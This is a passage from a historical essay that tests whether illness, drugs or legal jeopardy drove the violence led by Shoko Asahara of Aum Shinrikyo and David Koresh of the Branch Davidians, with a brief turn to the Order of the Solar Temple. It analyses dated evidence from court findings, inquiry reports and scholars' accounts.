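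The illness may therefore explain part of the change in his doctrine, but it probably doesn't explain the killings, because the steps that led to them had other causes. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's online *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Asahara was still optimistic in August 1988, when Aum opened a commune at Kamikuishiki, near Mount Fuji. Around September he grew frustrated with his disciples' slow progress and began beating the reluctant ones, including his wife. That autumn a disciple, Terayuki Majima, died during a cold-water immersion that Asahara had ordered. Aum was trying to register as a religious organization at the time, and news of the death could have ruined its chances. The leaders secretly cremated the body.

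Shuji Taguchi, a member who had helped with the cover-up, lost faith and decided to leave and report the death. In early February 1989, on Asahara's instructions, senior followers strangled Taguchi with a rope in a container that Aum used for solitary training. *Other Violent Incidents*, by Japan's Ministry of Justice, summarizes the thirteen cases in which a court convicted Asahara, and Taguchi's killing is the earliest.

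Asahara explained the murder with the doctrine of *poa*. In Tibetan Buddhism, the word refers to rituals that help a dead person towards a better rebirth, but Asahara extended it to include killing. He claimed that Taguchi would have earned ages in hell by damaging Aum's mission, so followers who killed him first were saving him.

The next victim was Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented the Aum Victims' Society, a group of former members and members' families. Aum sold vials of Asahara's blood to followers, claiming that Kyoto University had tested it and found unique DNA. Sakamoto discovered that the university had done no such test and planned to publicize this and sue for fraud. On 4 November 1989 Aum members broke into his home and killed him, his wife Satoko and their fourteen-month-old son.

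Wessinger wonders whether Asahara remembered losing his herbal business in 1982 after making false claims. Whether or not he did, the motive in both cases was to silence someone who could prove something damaging. Asahara was in legal danger in 1989, but mostly because of what he and his aides had already done. Followers noticed his illness in 1994, more than four years later.

### Attempts at mass killing before 1994

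Asahara's humiliation in the February 1990 election, when he got 1,783 votes, made him willing to consider violence on a larger scale. He claimed that a conspiracy had wrecked his campaign. At a seminar on the island of Ishigaki that spring, he gave up on saving anyone but his followers and announced that mass destruction would have to purify the world.

Some of his followers were already trying to bring it about. By the World Religions and Spirituality Project's dating, Aum set up laboratories in March or April 1990, and members released what they hoped was botulinum, the toxin that causes botulism, in Tokyo to punish the voters. The attack failed, and Wessinger reports that the toxin did not kill even the animals Aum tested it on. In October 1992 Asahara took doctors and scientists to Zaire on a supposed medical mission, hoping to bring back the Ebola virus, but they returned without it.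 In June 1993 members used a rooftop fan to spray Tokyo with what they believed was anthrax, and neighbours complained of a nauseating smell and stained cars.

Of the weapons Aum tried to make, sarin was the one that worked. Its chemists made some in 1993, and from about November that year the group was building and equipping a sarin plant at Kamikuishiki. The Ministry of Justice states that Asahara nearly completed the plant, which he intended to use to murder an unspecified number of people.

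Aum had been trying to kill large numbers of strangers since 1990, but its early attempts failed because its germs were harmless. The deaths alone, from a handful of individual murders until 1994 and then two attacks on crowds, make it look as though Asahara's mental state had suddenly changed shortly before those attacks. The first attempt came more than three years before the gas claims and about four years before the reports of hoarseness and LSD, so none of those can explain the decision to kill on that scale. Only the illness of 1988 came earlier, two years before the first attempt, with an election defeat in between.

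### What was wrong with Asahara in 1994?

The evidence for the later illness is thin and comes mainly from Ian Reader, a scholar of Japanese religions, whom Walliss quotes. Followers and former followers said Asahara often looked ill in 1994 and spoke in a husky voice. When police arrested him on 16 May 1995, he was overweight and in poor condition, and there were many rumours that he was dying of liver failure or something similar.

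His condition when he was arrested is weak evidence of his health in March, because he had spent the weeks in between as a fugitive. Police found him in a hidden cubicle between two floors of a building at Kamikuishiki. The rumour of liver failure is even less convincing, since he lived for another twenty-three years, until the government executed him in July 2018. He may have had a lesser liver complaint or another disease, but he was not a dying man rushing to act. Unlike Jones and Applewhite, he does not seem to have told followers that he had a fatal disease.

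Asahara's poor health probably did little harm to his authority. In a book published in English as *Declaring Myself the Christ* (1992), he claimed to be the Lamb of God, who absorbed his disciples' bad karma, the moral residue of their deeds, and became ill as a result. Followers who accepted this doctrine would expect him to be hoarse and exhausted. He also gave his poor eyesight a religious meaning, announcing that Nostradamus had foretold a blind messiah. Loss of health is one of Walliss's three kinds of crisis, but in Aum the leader's sickness seems to have supported his claims.

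LSD is also hard to identify as a cause of Aum's violence. Wessinger dates Aum's manufacture of drugs to 1994, when its chemists made LSD, mescaline, methamphetamine and others for use in initiations, and believers credited the resulting visions to the guru's power. The writer D. W. Brackett reported in 1996 that Asahara had sampled the first batches of LSD, whereas Jones used stimulants and sedatives for years. LSD may have influenced Asahara's visions in the last year, but the sarin plant was already under construction by then.

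### Gas attacks and Aum's own leaks

Asahara's claims that enemies were gassing Aum look like the clearest symptom of paranoia, and they are well dated. He first mentioned sarin in public on 9 April 1993, as a weapon Japan needed for its defence. In October 1993 Aum began to allege that someone was using it against the communes. On 11 March 1994 Asahara said he had been a target. Ten days later he blamed the American and Japanese governments and said the attacks had begun in 1989. In April Aum also accused the US air force.

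The timing is suspicious, because by October 1993 Aum had a new facility at Kamikuishiki where its chief chemist made sarin, mustard gas and other poisons. Members may have been breathing gas that leaked from it. In July 1994 gas from the site killed leaves and plants nearby, and neighbours complained of the smell. Police later identified the gas as sarin. A nerve-gas leak could well cause sore eyes, tight chests and headaches in people living beside the plant, and a story about American aircraft would explain their symptoms without revealing the plant. Asahara himself may have inhaled something, which could explain his husky voice, though nobody has shown this.

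Leaks cannot account for everything Aum alleged. Its publications dated the first attacks to 1989 and the first illnesses at Kamikuishiki to 1992, before its chemists had made any sarin. Members also had many other reasons to be ill. They fasted, slept little, sat in scalding or near-freezing water and took drugs, and the authorities later found malnourished children in the communes, some with pneumonia.

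Wessinger concludes that some of the allegations were a cover for the weapons programme and its accidents, and Asahara's actions in January 1995 support this. On New Year's Day the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* linked the poisonings in Matsumoto to the gas at Kamikuishiki. In response, Asahara ordered his followers to destroy their stock of sarin, which shows that he knew where the gas came from. They also disguised the plant as a temple with a large styrofoam Buddha. Aum then held a press conference to accuse the United States of spraying the group with sarin and mustard gas.

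However, the inner circle did act on some of its conspiracy theories when no outsider was watching. After the Kobe earthquake of 17 January 1995, Hideo Murai, Aum's chief scientist, told the press that the US military had caused it with an electromagnetic device. Aum's scientists then went to a museum in Belgrade to study the papers of the inventor Nikola Tesla, hoping to build such a device themselves, which suggests that they believed the story. Time's *Japan's Prophet of Poison*, published soon after the subway attack, describes a video in which Asahara told followers that the poison gas had come "unmistakably" from the US. He probably lied about the gas while believing in the enemies, so the gas claims on their own are weak evidence that he had lost touch with reality.

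### Did paranoia change who died?

Asahara's choice of victims is better evidence, because he had no audience to impress when he made it. The people his followers killed in 1989 could have exposed Aum, but by 1994 suspicion was enough to get someone killed. In July that year Asahara took one follower for a spy, and senior members tortured the man and then strangled him because they thought he would be a nuisance if they let him live. In December Asahara was investigating a lay follower who, he had heard, wanted to start a breakaway faction, and the name of a company employee who knew the follower came up. Asahara decided that the employee was a spy, and his followers killed the man on a street in Osaka with an injection of VX, a nerve agent more toxic than sarin.

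Here Asahara's paranoia plausibly led to people's deaths. But Aum was also under more pressure in 1994. About twenty-five members defected that year, any of whom could have talked to the police, and Aum set up a team to stop others from leaving. Most of the outsiders it attacked around this time were real opponents, including a lawyer who counselled followers, a journalist who had written critical books, an eighty-three-year-old man who had sheltered defectors, and the head of the Victims' Society.

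The attack in Matsumoto, a city in central Japan, also had a practical aim, which was to help Aum win a lawsuit. Aum had bought land there without revealing who it was, and the owner tried to cancel the sale when he found out. Three judges were about to rule on the dispute. On the night of 27 June 1994, members vaporized sarin near the judges' homes and spread it with a large fan. By the Ministry of Justice's count, they killed eight people and injured about 140. Judges were among the injured, and the court postponed the case. Asahara was certainly grandiose by then. At around the same time, he had about a hundred of his leaders swear loyalty to a new Aum government with himself as its sacred ruler.

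### The expected raid

On 28 February 1995 Aum members seized Kiyoshi Kariya, an official at a notary's office, on a Tokyo street. His sister had given Aum a great deal of money and then gone into hiding, and they wanted to know where she was. He died the next day of the anaesthetics they gave him. The police soon linked Aum to his disappearance and prepared to search its buildings.

Wessinger reports that around 17 March police told journalists that 2,000 officers would raid Aum on 20 March. Aum also had members in the armed forces, whose units went on alert, so its leaders had more than one way to learn of the raid. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project, Asahara learned of the raid and gave the order to prepare sarin on 18 March. On 19 March police in Osaka broke into an Aum office, freed a student and arrested four members. Time reports that Aum's lawyers responded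 with a lawsuit.

During the next morning's rush hour, followers used umbrella tips to puncture plastic bags of sarin on trains that ran through Kasumigaseki, the station for the government ministries and the National Police Agency. They had made the sarin from an ingredient that Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor in the inner circle, had buried in January, when Asahara wanted everything destroyed. Thirteen people died and more than 5,800 were injured. Two days later about 3,500 police and soldiers raided Aum's centres anyway.

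The Tokyo District Court, which sentenced Asahara to death on 27 February 2004, found that he had ordered the attack to throw the capital into confusion and so prevent the raid. It also found that he had armed Aum because he dreamed of ruling Japan. Some people have interpreted the attack as the start of Armageddon, the final war that Asahara had predicted first for 1999, then for 1997 and finally for 1995. The World Religions and Spirituality Project considers the raid the more likely reason. Both motives could have played a part, because Asahara had less to lose by starting a war he had already predicted for that year.

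Some evidence suggests that the expected raid brought the violence forward. A notebook belonging to Kiyohide Hayakawa, another senior aide, indicated a coup planned for November 1995, and Ikuo Hayashi, a doctor who released sarin on one of the trains, later testified about plans for urban guerrilla war that month. If these accounts are accurate, Aum intended mass violence in any case, and the expected raid explains why the attack that killed thirteen people came in March.

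The police raid was the most accurate of Asahara's fears. The police were coming when he thought they were, and he was about to lose his liberty. Legal jeopardy is therefore the one form of decline that clearly set off an attack in Aum. That jeopardy came from the group's earlier killings, since the police would have had much less reason to come without the gas attack in Matsumoto and the abduction of Kariya.

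### Lifton and Reader

Writers who accept this sequence still disagree about where Asahara's paranoia came from. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed former members for *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999), explains it through the bond between guru and disciples. He describes a grandiose and suspicious man whose followers' worship kept him psychologically stable. At school Asahara had dominated boys who could see less than he could, and in Aum he again needed people who depended on him.

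In Lifton's account, the arrangement between Asahara and his disciples worked as long as they kept confirming that he was a saviour. Each doubt or defection threatened his sense of who he was, so he attributed it to enemies and demanded more devotion. He had long imagined the end of the world, and his disciples' belief turned the fantasy into a joint project. Modern weapons then made it seem possible for a small group to carry it out. Lifton did not examine Asahara and based this diagnosis on the accounts of people who had lived with him. Asahara's personality had been much the same since school, so it cannot by itself explain why the killing began in 1989.

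In a 2015 article for the online magazine Fair Observer, Reader starts his explanation with Aum's failing mission. Asahara had said that 30,000 advanced practitioners could avert the apocalypse, but Aum never came near that number. Wessinger reports that 537 people became renunciants between 1986 and 1990, but only 43 did in the next two years. Asahara blamed the world rather than his own harsh methods, and held that it deserved punishment for turning its back on the truth.

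In Reader's account, Aum then hid Majima's death, which left it with a secret that any investigator might uncover, so its leaders came to regard every critic as a mortal threat. Rejection by voters, the press and the communes' neighbours seemed to prove them right. In his profile of Aum for the World Religions and Spirituality Project, Reader writes that Asahara became increasingly paranoid after being shaken by the crimes his mission had produced. This account reverses the popular explanation, because the violence comes first and the leader's decline is one of its effects.

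Reader also gives the disciples much of the responsibility. Nakagawa, a doctor, was elated when Asahara chose him to help kill Sakamoto, because he took it to mean that he had reached a high spiritual level. Senior members competed for Asahara's favour and suggested people to kill. These disciples might well have gone on killing under a healthy guru if he still approved.

The dates support Reader's account, at least for the first murders. The beatings began before Aum had faced serious opposition, and the talk of persecution became prominent only after the Sakamoto murders. But his account is incomplete, because Asahara was already blaming the world's troubles on a conspiracy of power-hungry interests, including the US government, in the late 1980s. Many other prophets have also failed, hidden something shameful and felt rejected without building a nerve-gas plant. Lifton's account of a man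 who could not bear contradiction, surrounded by people who never contradicted him, better explains why Asahara's group built one.

### The question of competence

Asahara's trial opened in April 1996. He claimed that his disciples had committed the crimes without him, and presented himself as a blind man whose lieutenants had not told him what they were doing. He interrupted witnesses, refused to cooperate with his lawyers and eventually stopped communicating with them. Reader thinks Asahara suffered a general mental collapse. He also suggests, more cautiously, that some form of collapse may have begun before the subway attack, because Asahara's statements had become so full of paranoid images.

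Asahara's lawyers argued on appeal that he could no longer understand the proceedings, and did not submit their written grounds by the deadline. The Tokyo High Court appointed a psychiatrist, who reported in February 2006 that Asahara was fit to stand trial. Psychiatrists who saw him for the defence disagreed. The High Court dismissed the appeal in March because of the missed deadline, and the Supreme Court made the death sentence final that September.

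These rulings concerned whether Asahara could follow an appeal eleven years after the attack. They do not establish his mental state when he ordered it. The District Court had held him fully responsible, and his orders are the best evidence of his condition at the time. In the three months before his followers released sarin on the Tokyo subway, he had the group's sarin destroyed when a newspaper came close to the truth, and had more made when he learned of the planned raid.

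## David Koresh: legal exposure and a gunshot wound

David Koresh is the hardest case for the claim. He was thirty-three when agents of the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) raided his community at Mount Carmel, near Waco, on 28 February 1993. Far more people watched, recorded and analysed him than studied the Ugandan leaders, but nobody has produced good evidence that he was ill, dependent on drugs or losing touch with reality before the raid.

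Walliss calls the Branch Davidians "perhaps the exception" to his argument about charismatic crises. He is less careful about health. He names only Joseph Kibwetere of the Ugandan movement as free of ill health, which implies that Koresh was ill, but he never discusses Koresh's health. Koresh's best-documented ailment was an infected bullet wound from the group's first battle with the government.

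| Date | Koresh's condition and legal position | Steps towards violence |
|---|---|---|
| About 1991 | No known illness | Teaches a ten-year-old how to shoot herself |
| 1992 | Child-abuse inquiry, custody case, weapons investigation | Tells a social worker to expect a fiery end |
| 25–28 February 1993 | Magistrate issues an arrest warrant; a bullet hits him in the raid | Gun battle kills four agents and six Davidians |
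| March 1993 | Wound infected, moods changeable | Reports a dream of fire; someone inside talks of suicide |
| 14–19 April 1993 | Promises to surrender after finishing a manuscript | Followers pour fuel as tanks pump in tear gas |

### Claims, drugs and seizures

Koresh, born Vernon Howell, arrived at Mount Carmel in 1981 and took his new name in 1990, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Branch Davidian Timeline*. *David Koresh and the Branch Davidians*, an entry in CDAMM, an academic dictionary of apocalyptic movements, dates his leadership of the core group to 1984. He claimed to be the son of God and the Lamb of Revelation, who opens a scroll closed with seven seals, so his followers believed that only he could explain the seals.

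A psychiatrist might call these claims delusions, but Koresh had been making similar ones for years, and nothing shows that they were growing wilder by 1993. Marc Breault, a follower who broke with him in 1989, swore an affidavit in 1990 about Koresh's manipulation, theology and hold over the group. Breault was not a neutral witness. During the siege he asked the FBI to let him debate Koresh on the radio, to prove that he knew the Bible better. Still, his description of Koresh closely resembles the one the FBI's consultants gave three years later, which counts against a recent change.

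The suggestion of drugs came from the ATF. An ATF coordinator wanted help from military units assigned to drug enforcement, and in February 1993 prepared letters stating that the group was believed to be producing methamphetamine. When an agent applied for warrants three weeks later, his affidavit did not mention drugs. The original allegation was about making drugs, and there is no sign that Koresh took any.

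The only evidence that Koresh was ill before the raid comes from one FBI query. On 15 March the FBI asked Roger Bell, of the University of Louisville's psychiatry department, whether Koresh might have a seizure disorder, because it had heard that he sometimes stared into space, hallucinated or flew into sudden rages. Bell replied the next day that this was possible, based on "very, very fragmentary information". The episodes are undated, so they cannot show that Koresh was getting worse.

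### Courts, social workers and the ATF

Koresh faced legal jeopardy, as he had before. In the late 1980s he stood trial over a violent dispute with George Roden, a rival for control of Mount Carmel who had challenged him to resurrect a corpse. Christian Research Institute's *The Branch Davidians*, a hostile account by an evangelical organisation, reports that Koresh and his co-defendants left court free.

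Koresh faced three legal threats in 1992. Texas child-protection workers investigated allegations that he was abusing children and closed the case without charges. In Michigan, David Jewell, whose former wife lived at Mount Carmel, went to court to keep their daughter Kiri away from the group, and the girl stayed with her father. In the middle of the year, the ATF began investigating the community's weapons. On 25 February 1993, a magistrate issued warrants to arrest Koresh and search the property for illegal explosive devices. The ATF's affidavit also included the child abuse allegations.

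Jones threatened mass suicide in the Stoen case, but Koresh is not known to have done so over Kiri Jewell. For most of a year of investigation, nobody at Mount Carmel killed anyone.

Koresh had already taught his followers to expect violent death, and perhaps to choose it. Some of the evidence comes from the *Final Report to the Deputy Attorney General* (Danforth, 2000), on the government's conduct at Waco. Kiri Jewell told Congress that when she was ten, Koresh had shown her how to kill herself with a gun. She was fourteen when she testified in 1995, so this probably happened around 1991, before the weapons investigation. Dana Okimoto, a former member, told the authorities on 3 March 1993 that Koresh had left instructions in case he died first. The women were to kill themselves or have the men help them, and the men were to go on a shooting spree before dying.

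Okimoto's statement carries more weight than most because she made it six weeks before the fire. So do the accounts that children who left during the siege gave to Bruce Perry, a trauma psychiatrist, since they also predate the fire. The children said Koresh had taught them that "bad guys" from outside would kill him and his followers, and that he would return to punish the killers. Many of them already spoke of their parents as dead. They had just lived through a gun battle, which may have affected their answers. But Joyce Sparks, a child-protection worker, also recalled Koresh telling her on an earlier visit that Mount Carmel would end in fire or an explosion.

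These lessons count against the strong form of the claim because they came before any documented decline. They also complicate any diagnosis of paranoia, because Koresh predicted that armed government agents would attack him, and they did.

### The raid and the wound

On the morning of the raid, Robert Rodriguez, an undercover ATF agent, was talking to Koresh inside the building and realised that Koresh knew the ATF was coming. Rodriguez warned his supervisors, who went ahead. Three Davidians later said that Koresh and several other men had armed themselves and were ready to fire. Who fired first is still disputed, and Danforth's remit did not cover the question.

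Four agents and six Davidians died that day. Danforth concluded that members of the group had deliberately shot three of the six at close range. If so, some Davidians were willing to kill fellow members within hours of the first shot, before Koresh's wound could have affected his judgement for long.

A bullet had hit Koresh in the abdomen. On 8 March he sent out a videotape in which he lifted his shirt to show the wound. Two doctors watched the tape for the FBI three days later. Both thought the wound was infected but not life-threatening, though one warned that without treatment the infection could spread to his major organs and kill him. The FBI sent in medical supplies for the wounded. Koresh did not surrender, which would have allowed him to be treated in a hospital.

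The tape is also the best evidence of his mental state early in the siege. C. Di Giovanni, a psychiatrist who spent 27 to 29 March at Waco, studied it and found that Koresh spoke at a normal pace and tone, completed his thoughts and answered people directly. He moved stiffly because of his injuries. On the tape, eight days after being shot, Koresh showed none of the slurring and confusion of Jones's last months.

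The FBI's Behavioral Sciences Unit, which profiled violent offenders, noted that in the negotiations Koresh could be friendly or angry, upbeat or morose, pragmatic or delusional. He promised to come out on 2 March if broadcasters aired his sermon, then announced that God had told him to wait. About a week later he refused to speak to negotiators for two days. A man with an infected wound, surrounded by armoured vehicles and facing prosecution over the deaths of four agents, could behave like this without any underlying illness. The unit also remarked that he showed little stress in conditions most people would find extremely stressful, which is hard to reconcile with mental deterioration.

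### What the profilers and psychiatrists concluded

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Report to the Deputy Attorney General on the Events at Waco, Texas* (1993) summarises the advice that the FBI received during the siege. The department was reviewing its own agency, so its judgement of how well the FBI used the advice deserves some caution. The report's dated accounts of the experts' memoranda are more useful, because the experts wrote most of the memoranda without knowing how the siege would end.

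None of the experts examined Koresh, and they disagreed about whether he was insane. On 5 March Park Dietz, a forensic psychiatrist who had listened to the negotiations, described him as an antisocial and narcissistic manipulator with an elaborate system of grandiose delusions. Anthony Pinizotto, an FBI psychologist, considered him a con artist with psychopathic traits. Di Giovanni found no psychosis and did not think Koresh's religious beliefs were delusions, because religion rests on faith and many people shared his. In mid-April Joseph Krofcheck, a psychiatrist, and Clinton Van Zandt, an FBI profiler, called Koresh a functional, paranoid-type psychotic who drifted in and out of his delusions as it suited him.

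The experts were looking at different material, which may be why their opinions seem to show a con man turning into a psychotic between March and April. Di Giovanni relied heavily on a video of Koresh with his children. Krofcheck and Van Zandt analysed a dictated letter of 9 April, full of biblical threats against Babylon. A preacher would sound more extreme in a prophetic letter to his enemies than in a home video, whatever his mental state.

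They also disagreed about suicide. Dietz feared from 2 March that Koresh had made a suicide pact with his followers. Di Giovanni thought he would sooner sacrifice other people than himself. Murray Miron, a professor of psycholinguistics who analysed the April letters, thought Koresh was waiting for an assault and meant to fight. Krofcheck and Van Zandt believed he was willing to die and take everyone with him. On 28 March the FBI compiled all the Davidians' references to suicide and found no consistent pattern.

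The sharpest disagreement was over whether to put tactical pressure on the Davidians. FBI profilers Peter Smerick and Mark Young argued in a memorandum of 5 March that the usual mixture of talks and a growing show of force could backfire and cost lives, because these "hostages" wanted to be there and would see tanks as proof that Koresh's prophecy was right. On 7 March they predicted that the Davidians would fight to the death if the FBI moved against the building. The next day they recommended pulling back and called tactical pressure "the absolute last option".

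On 9 March Smerick and Young changed their advice. They wrote that negotiation had achieved little and that the FBI should consider measures such as turning the utilities on and off and moving equipment suddenly, but they still urged extreme caution. Smerick later said he had written the memoranda because he feared that commanders were rushing towards a tactical solution.

Dietz was inconsistent too. On 5 March he suggested making loud noise outside to stop people in the building from talking to one another. By 17 April he was complaining that actions such as shutting off the electricity had repeatedly undermined the negotiators. But he had doubted from the start that talking would work. He thought Koresh dreaded prison and would choose death over losing power.

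Dietz also thought Koresh's grandiosity was stronger than his sense of persecution, and that this kept him fairly friendly. He predicted that if the balance shifted, Koresh would become less communicative, more accusatory and more dangerous. The letter of 9 April fits this prediction, which would mean the siege caused any decline.

Some later events support the profilers who opposed pressure. Thirty-five people came out between 28 February and 23 March, and only two after that. The FBI had cut off the power on 12 March and cleared away the Davidians' vehicles on 21 March, in each case after Koresh had let people go. Its own behavioural experts regarded both as mistakes. *Negotiations to End the Standoff with the Davidians* quotes the psychiatrist Alan Stone, who reviewed the siege for the government and wrote that the shift from conciliation to tactical pressure came "over the objections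 of the FBI's own experts". But Dietz had predicted on 2 March that Koresh would release nobody he cared about. If he was right, the departures stopped because Koresh had run out of people he was willing to lose.

### The letter of 14 April

On 14 April Koresh sent a letter promising to surrender once he had written his explanation of the Seven Seals. The FBI's behavioural scientists considered it another empty promise. Koresh had broken his word on 2 March, he would not give a consistent timetable, and Steve Schneider, his second in command, admitted he had not seen any of the writing.

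Two scholars of religion, Phillip Arnold and James Tabor, believed that Koresh meant his promise to come out. They thought he was reading the siege as the fifth seal, in which the faithful wait for a short time and are then killed. In a recorded discussion that reached him early in April, they argued that the wait could be long enough for him to write his message and deliver it to the world. Koresh wrote in his letter that he now had permission to do so and would come out when people such as Arnold and Tabor had copies. They thought he had found a reason in his own theology to leave alive, which he had not had in March.

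Smerick thought consulting more theologians would have been useless, since Koresh accepted no interpreter but himself. Yet on 17 March Schneider had asked for Arnold by name. The FBI refused a live call and sent in an audiotape instead. It consulted Glenn Hilburn, dean of religion at Baylor University in Waco, more often than any other theologian. Wessinger, who then chaired a scholarly group on new religious movements, recalls that the FBI consulted nobody she knew in that field.

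Some physical evidence supports the claim that Koresh was writing. Ruth Riddle, a Davidian whom an FBI agent pulled from the fire, had a computer disk containing his text on the First Seal, which Tabor and Arnold published in 1994. If he began around the date of the letter, he had finished one of the seven seals in five days and at that pace would have needed about another month. The scholars' reading of his theology is plausible, but neither it nor the disk proves that he would have come out when he finished. *Prologue for No More Wacos*, from a book attacking federal law enforcement, treats the letter as a surrender offer that the FBI chose to ignore. That assumes he would have kept his word, which became impossible to test after the FBI's tear-gas operation five days after the letter.

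The letter's sincerity matters less to the question of decline than the fact that Koresh was thinking ahead, whether he was planning his defence or stalling skilfully. Miron regarded the letter as a ploy to gain time, and pointed out that Koresh talked about book rights and about contacting his lawyer once he came out, which is unlike the self-blame and despair that usually precede suicide.

### What Danforth found about the fire

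At about 6 a.m. on 19 April, armoured vehicles began pushing tear gas into the building through holes they made in the walls. Shortly after noon, fires broke out in at least three places. Nine people escaped. Danforth concluded that Davidians had set the fires, that federal agents had not fired a shot that day, and that Koresh and some of his followers were responsible. The inquiry had strong evidence about who lit the fires. Hidden microphones recorded people discussing fuel, investigators found punctured fuel cans and a handmade torch, and two survivors described other members pouring or spreading fuel.

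The recordings also suggest that Koresh gave an order about the fuel. At 6:09 a.m. an unidentified man said, "David said we have to get the fuel on", though the tape was largely unintelligible until technicians enhanced it. Koresh was evidently still able to command his followers. At 7:21 a.m. two men agreed to light the fire only when the tanks came in. Around noon, according to the survivor Graeme Craddock, one man shouted to light it and another replied that they should wait and find out.

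Danforth was less sure what Koresh wanted from the fire. Survivors remembered Koresh teaching that fire would carry them straight to heaven. One survivor, Kathy Schroeder, recalled that shortly after the raid he described a dream in which they burned and rose. Arnold suggested instead that Koresh ordered a wall of flame for protection, like the furnace that Shadrach, Meshach and Abednego survive in the Book of Daniel. Danforth did not choose between these explanations, but held that Koresh's teaching made death by fire acceptable in either case.

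The injuries on the bodies are more consistent with deliberate death. At least twenty people had gunshot wounds, five of them children under fourteen, and someone had stabbed a three-year-old. Koresh died of a bullet to the forehead. Some of the shooting may have been meant to spare people from burning, so the wounds do not establish what he intended when the fuel was poured.

Danforth and Attorney General Janet Reno had agreed that the inquiry would investigate bad acts but not bad judgement. Its findings therefore do not show whether the Davidians would have burned Mount Carmel if the FBI had waited.

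### Which explanation fits the dates?

The decline explanation fits Koresh worst. He was already teaching about violent death before the gunfight, in which he was wounded, and the infection came later. His condition in April may have made him less willing to compromise, but the recordings and letters show that he was still issuing orders and making plans.

Koresh's legal jeopardy explains the raid better than it explains the fire. The ATF came because of its weapons investigation, and he met the agents armed. After four agents had died, he faced a long prison sentence, and Dietz's view that he dreaded prison helps explain why he stayed inside. But that danger was as great on 1 March as on 19 April, so it cannot explain the date of the fire.

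The siege, and above all the assault that ended it, fits best as the trigger of the deaths. For fifty days Koresh was wounded, faced a probable prison sentence and held a doctrine that allowed for death by fire, but the mass death came only after the tanks moved in, within hours. The Davidians had discussed keeping fire engines away as early as 17 April, and Schneider had joked on 18 April about becoming a charcoal briquette, so the gas did not give them the idea of a fire. The evidence is more consistent with a plan that depended on an attack. Wessinger accordingly classes the Branch Davidians as a group that law enforcement assaulted, separately from Peoples Temple and Aum.

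Koresh's personal situation had a smaller effect. With less to fear from a trial, he might have led his followers out in March, and about eighty-five people would not have been in the building when the tanks arrived.

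## Di Mambro, Jouret and Applewhite: real and imagined illness

No police force was surrounding the Order of the Solar Temple or Heaven's Gate when their members died, so neither case has an obvious trigger like the tanks at Waco. In both groups, the leader believed he had cancer. Joseph Di Mambro of the Solar Temple was certainly very ill, though perhaps not with cancer. Marshall Applewhite of Heaven's Gate did not have cancer. Members of both groups went on killing themselves after the leaders were dead.

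| Group and date | Leader's condition | Steps towards death |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Temple, 1990–1991 | Di Mambro's son exposes his faked miracles | Di Mambro begins to talk of a "transit" |
| Solar Temple, early 1993 | Police wiretaps record a depressed Luc Jouret | First text explaining the departure; attempt to buy silenced guns |
| Solar Temple, 1994 | Di Mambro is gravely ill and fears surveillance | Fifty-three people die |
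| Solar Temple, 1995 and 1997 | Both leaders are dead | Twenty-one more people die |
| Heaven's Gate, 1985 | Co-leader Bonnie Lu Nettles dies of cancer | Applewhite changes his teaching about the body |
| Heaven's Gate, 1994 | Applewhite's health is getting worse | He asks followers about killing their bodies |
| Heaven's Gate, March 1997 | Applewhite thinks he has cancer | Thirty-nine people die |

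### What was wrong with Di Mambro?

Di Mambro was a French watchmaker and jeweller who took up esoteric religion as a young man. By 1971 he had been in legal trouble over swindling and bad cheques. During the 1970s he gathered a small commune near Geneva and claimed to take orders from hidden "Masters" in Zurich. Luc Jouret, a Belgian homeopathic doctor twenty-three years younger, joined in 1982. Di Mambro thought people would take a physician seriously, so he made Jouret the order's public speaker and stayed in the background. The order peaked at 442 members in January 1989, most of them in France, Switzerland and Quebec.

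By the autumn of 1994 Di Mambro was seventy and in very poor health, but writers differ over what was wrong with him. Walliss states that his liver was failing and that doctors had diagnosed cancer. Wessinger, whom Walliss cites, wrote that Di Mambro had kidney failure, incontinence and severe diabetes, and *believed* he had cancer. Wessinger drew on a 1996 article by the sociologist Susan Palmer. A popular account on Crime Library, which also draws on Palmer, gives the same list as Wessinger. The failing organ was therefore probably the kidney, which diabetes often damages, and Di Mambro may only have believed he had the cancer that many summaries of the case mention.

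None of these writers cites a medical record or says when Di Mambro's illness began. Without a starting date, nobody can show that it came before the plan to die. His diabetes may have preceded the plan if it was long-standing, but if his kidneys failed only in his last year, the plan was already several years old by then.

It is also hard to connect Di Mambro's illness to his followers' actions. The historian Jean-François Mayer worked on the Swiss police investigation and had access to the tapes, letters and computer files that survived the fires. In *Our terrestrial journey is coming to an end*, Mayer (1999) considers many possible causes of the deaths, but not Di Mambro's physical health. On a tape from the spring of 1994, Di Mambro told his closest followers that life had become "intolerable" and that he could not go on. The reasons he gave were that the whole world rejected the order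 and that members had betrayed it, though a man with failing kidneys might well speak of life that way.

His illness could still have made him impatient or careless of other people's lives. That is a reasonable guess about a dying man, but the only evidence for it is that he was ill.

### Jouret's conviction

Jouret's decline is much better documented. Early in 1993 the Quebec police were investigating a group called Q-37, which had supposedly threatened to assassinate public officials and which they later decided had never existed. An informer told them that a Solar Temple member was trying to buy three guns with silencers. Jouret had encouraged trusted members to get weapons illegally. The police tapped telephones for several weeks and arrested two members on 8 March, while Jouret was in Europe. The court gave Jouret and the two members a year's unsupervised probation each and fined each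 of them 1,000 Canadian dollars, payable to the Red Cross.

The punishment was mild, but the publicity badly damaged Jouret and the order. Newspapers printed extracts from the wiretaps. Jouret's lectures had drawn audiences of hundreds, and Hydro-Québec, the public electricity company, had once paid him as a motivational speaker. One of the two arrested members lost his management job at the company. Jouret could no longer get lecture bookings, so the order lost its main recruiter, and some embarrassed members left.

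Walliss thinks the verdict devastated Jouret and probably helped bring on the deaths. The wiretaps on which Jouret spoke of leaving the world are the best evidence of his mood, but they cannot show the effect of the verdict because, according to Mayer, the police made them in February and March 1993, before any court had sentenced him and partly before the arrests. Jouret may have heard about the investigation early, so fear of the police could have contributed. But he already longed to leave the world while he still had a career.

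Jouret's conviction may well have deepened a despair he already felt. It cannot have started the order's preparations, because he was convicted for trying to buy silenced guns, and Mayer takes that attempt as a sign that the leaders were already considering a departure. Jouret's state of mind did have practical consequences, because he supplied the poison that killed the inner circle in 1994.

### Faked miracles and demands for money

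Di Mambro's authority had been in trouble for longer than Jouret's. Fifteen members left after Di Mambro's son Elie exposed the staged apparitions in about 1990. Elie's doubts that the Masters of Zurich existed were more damaging, because Di Mambro justified his demands for obedience by claiming to pass on their orders.

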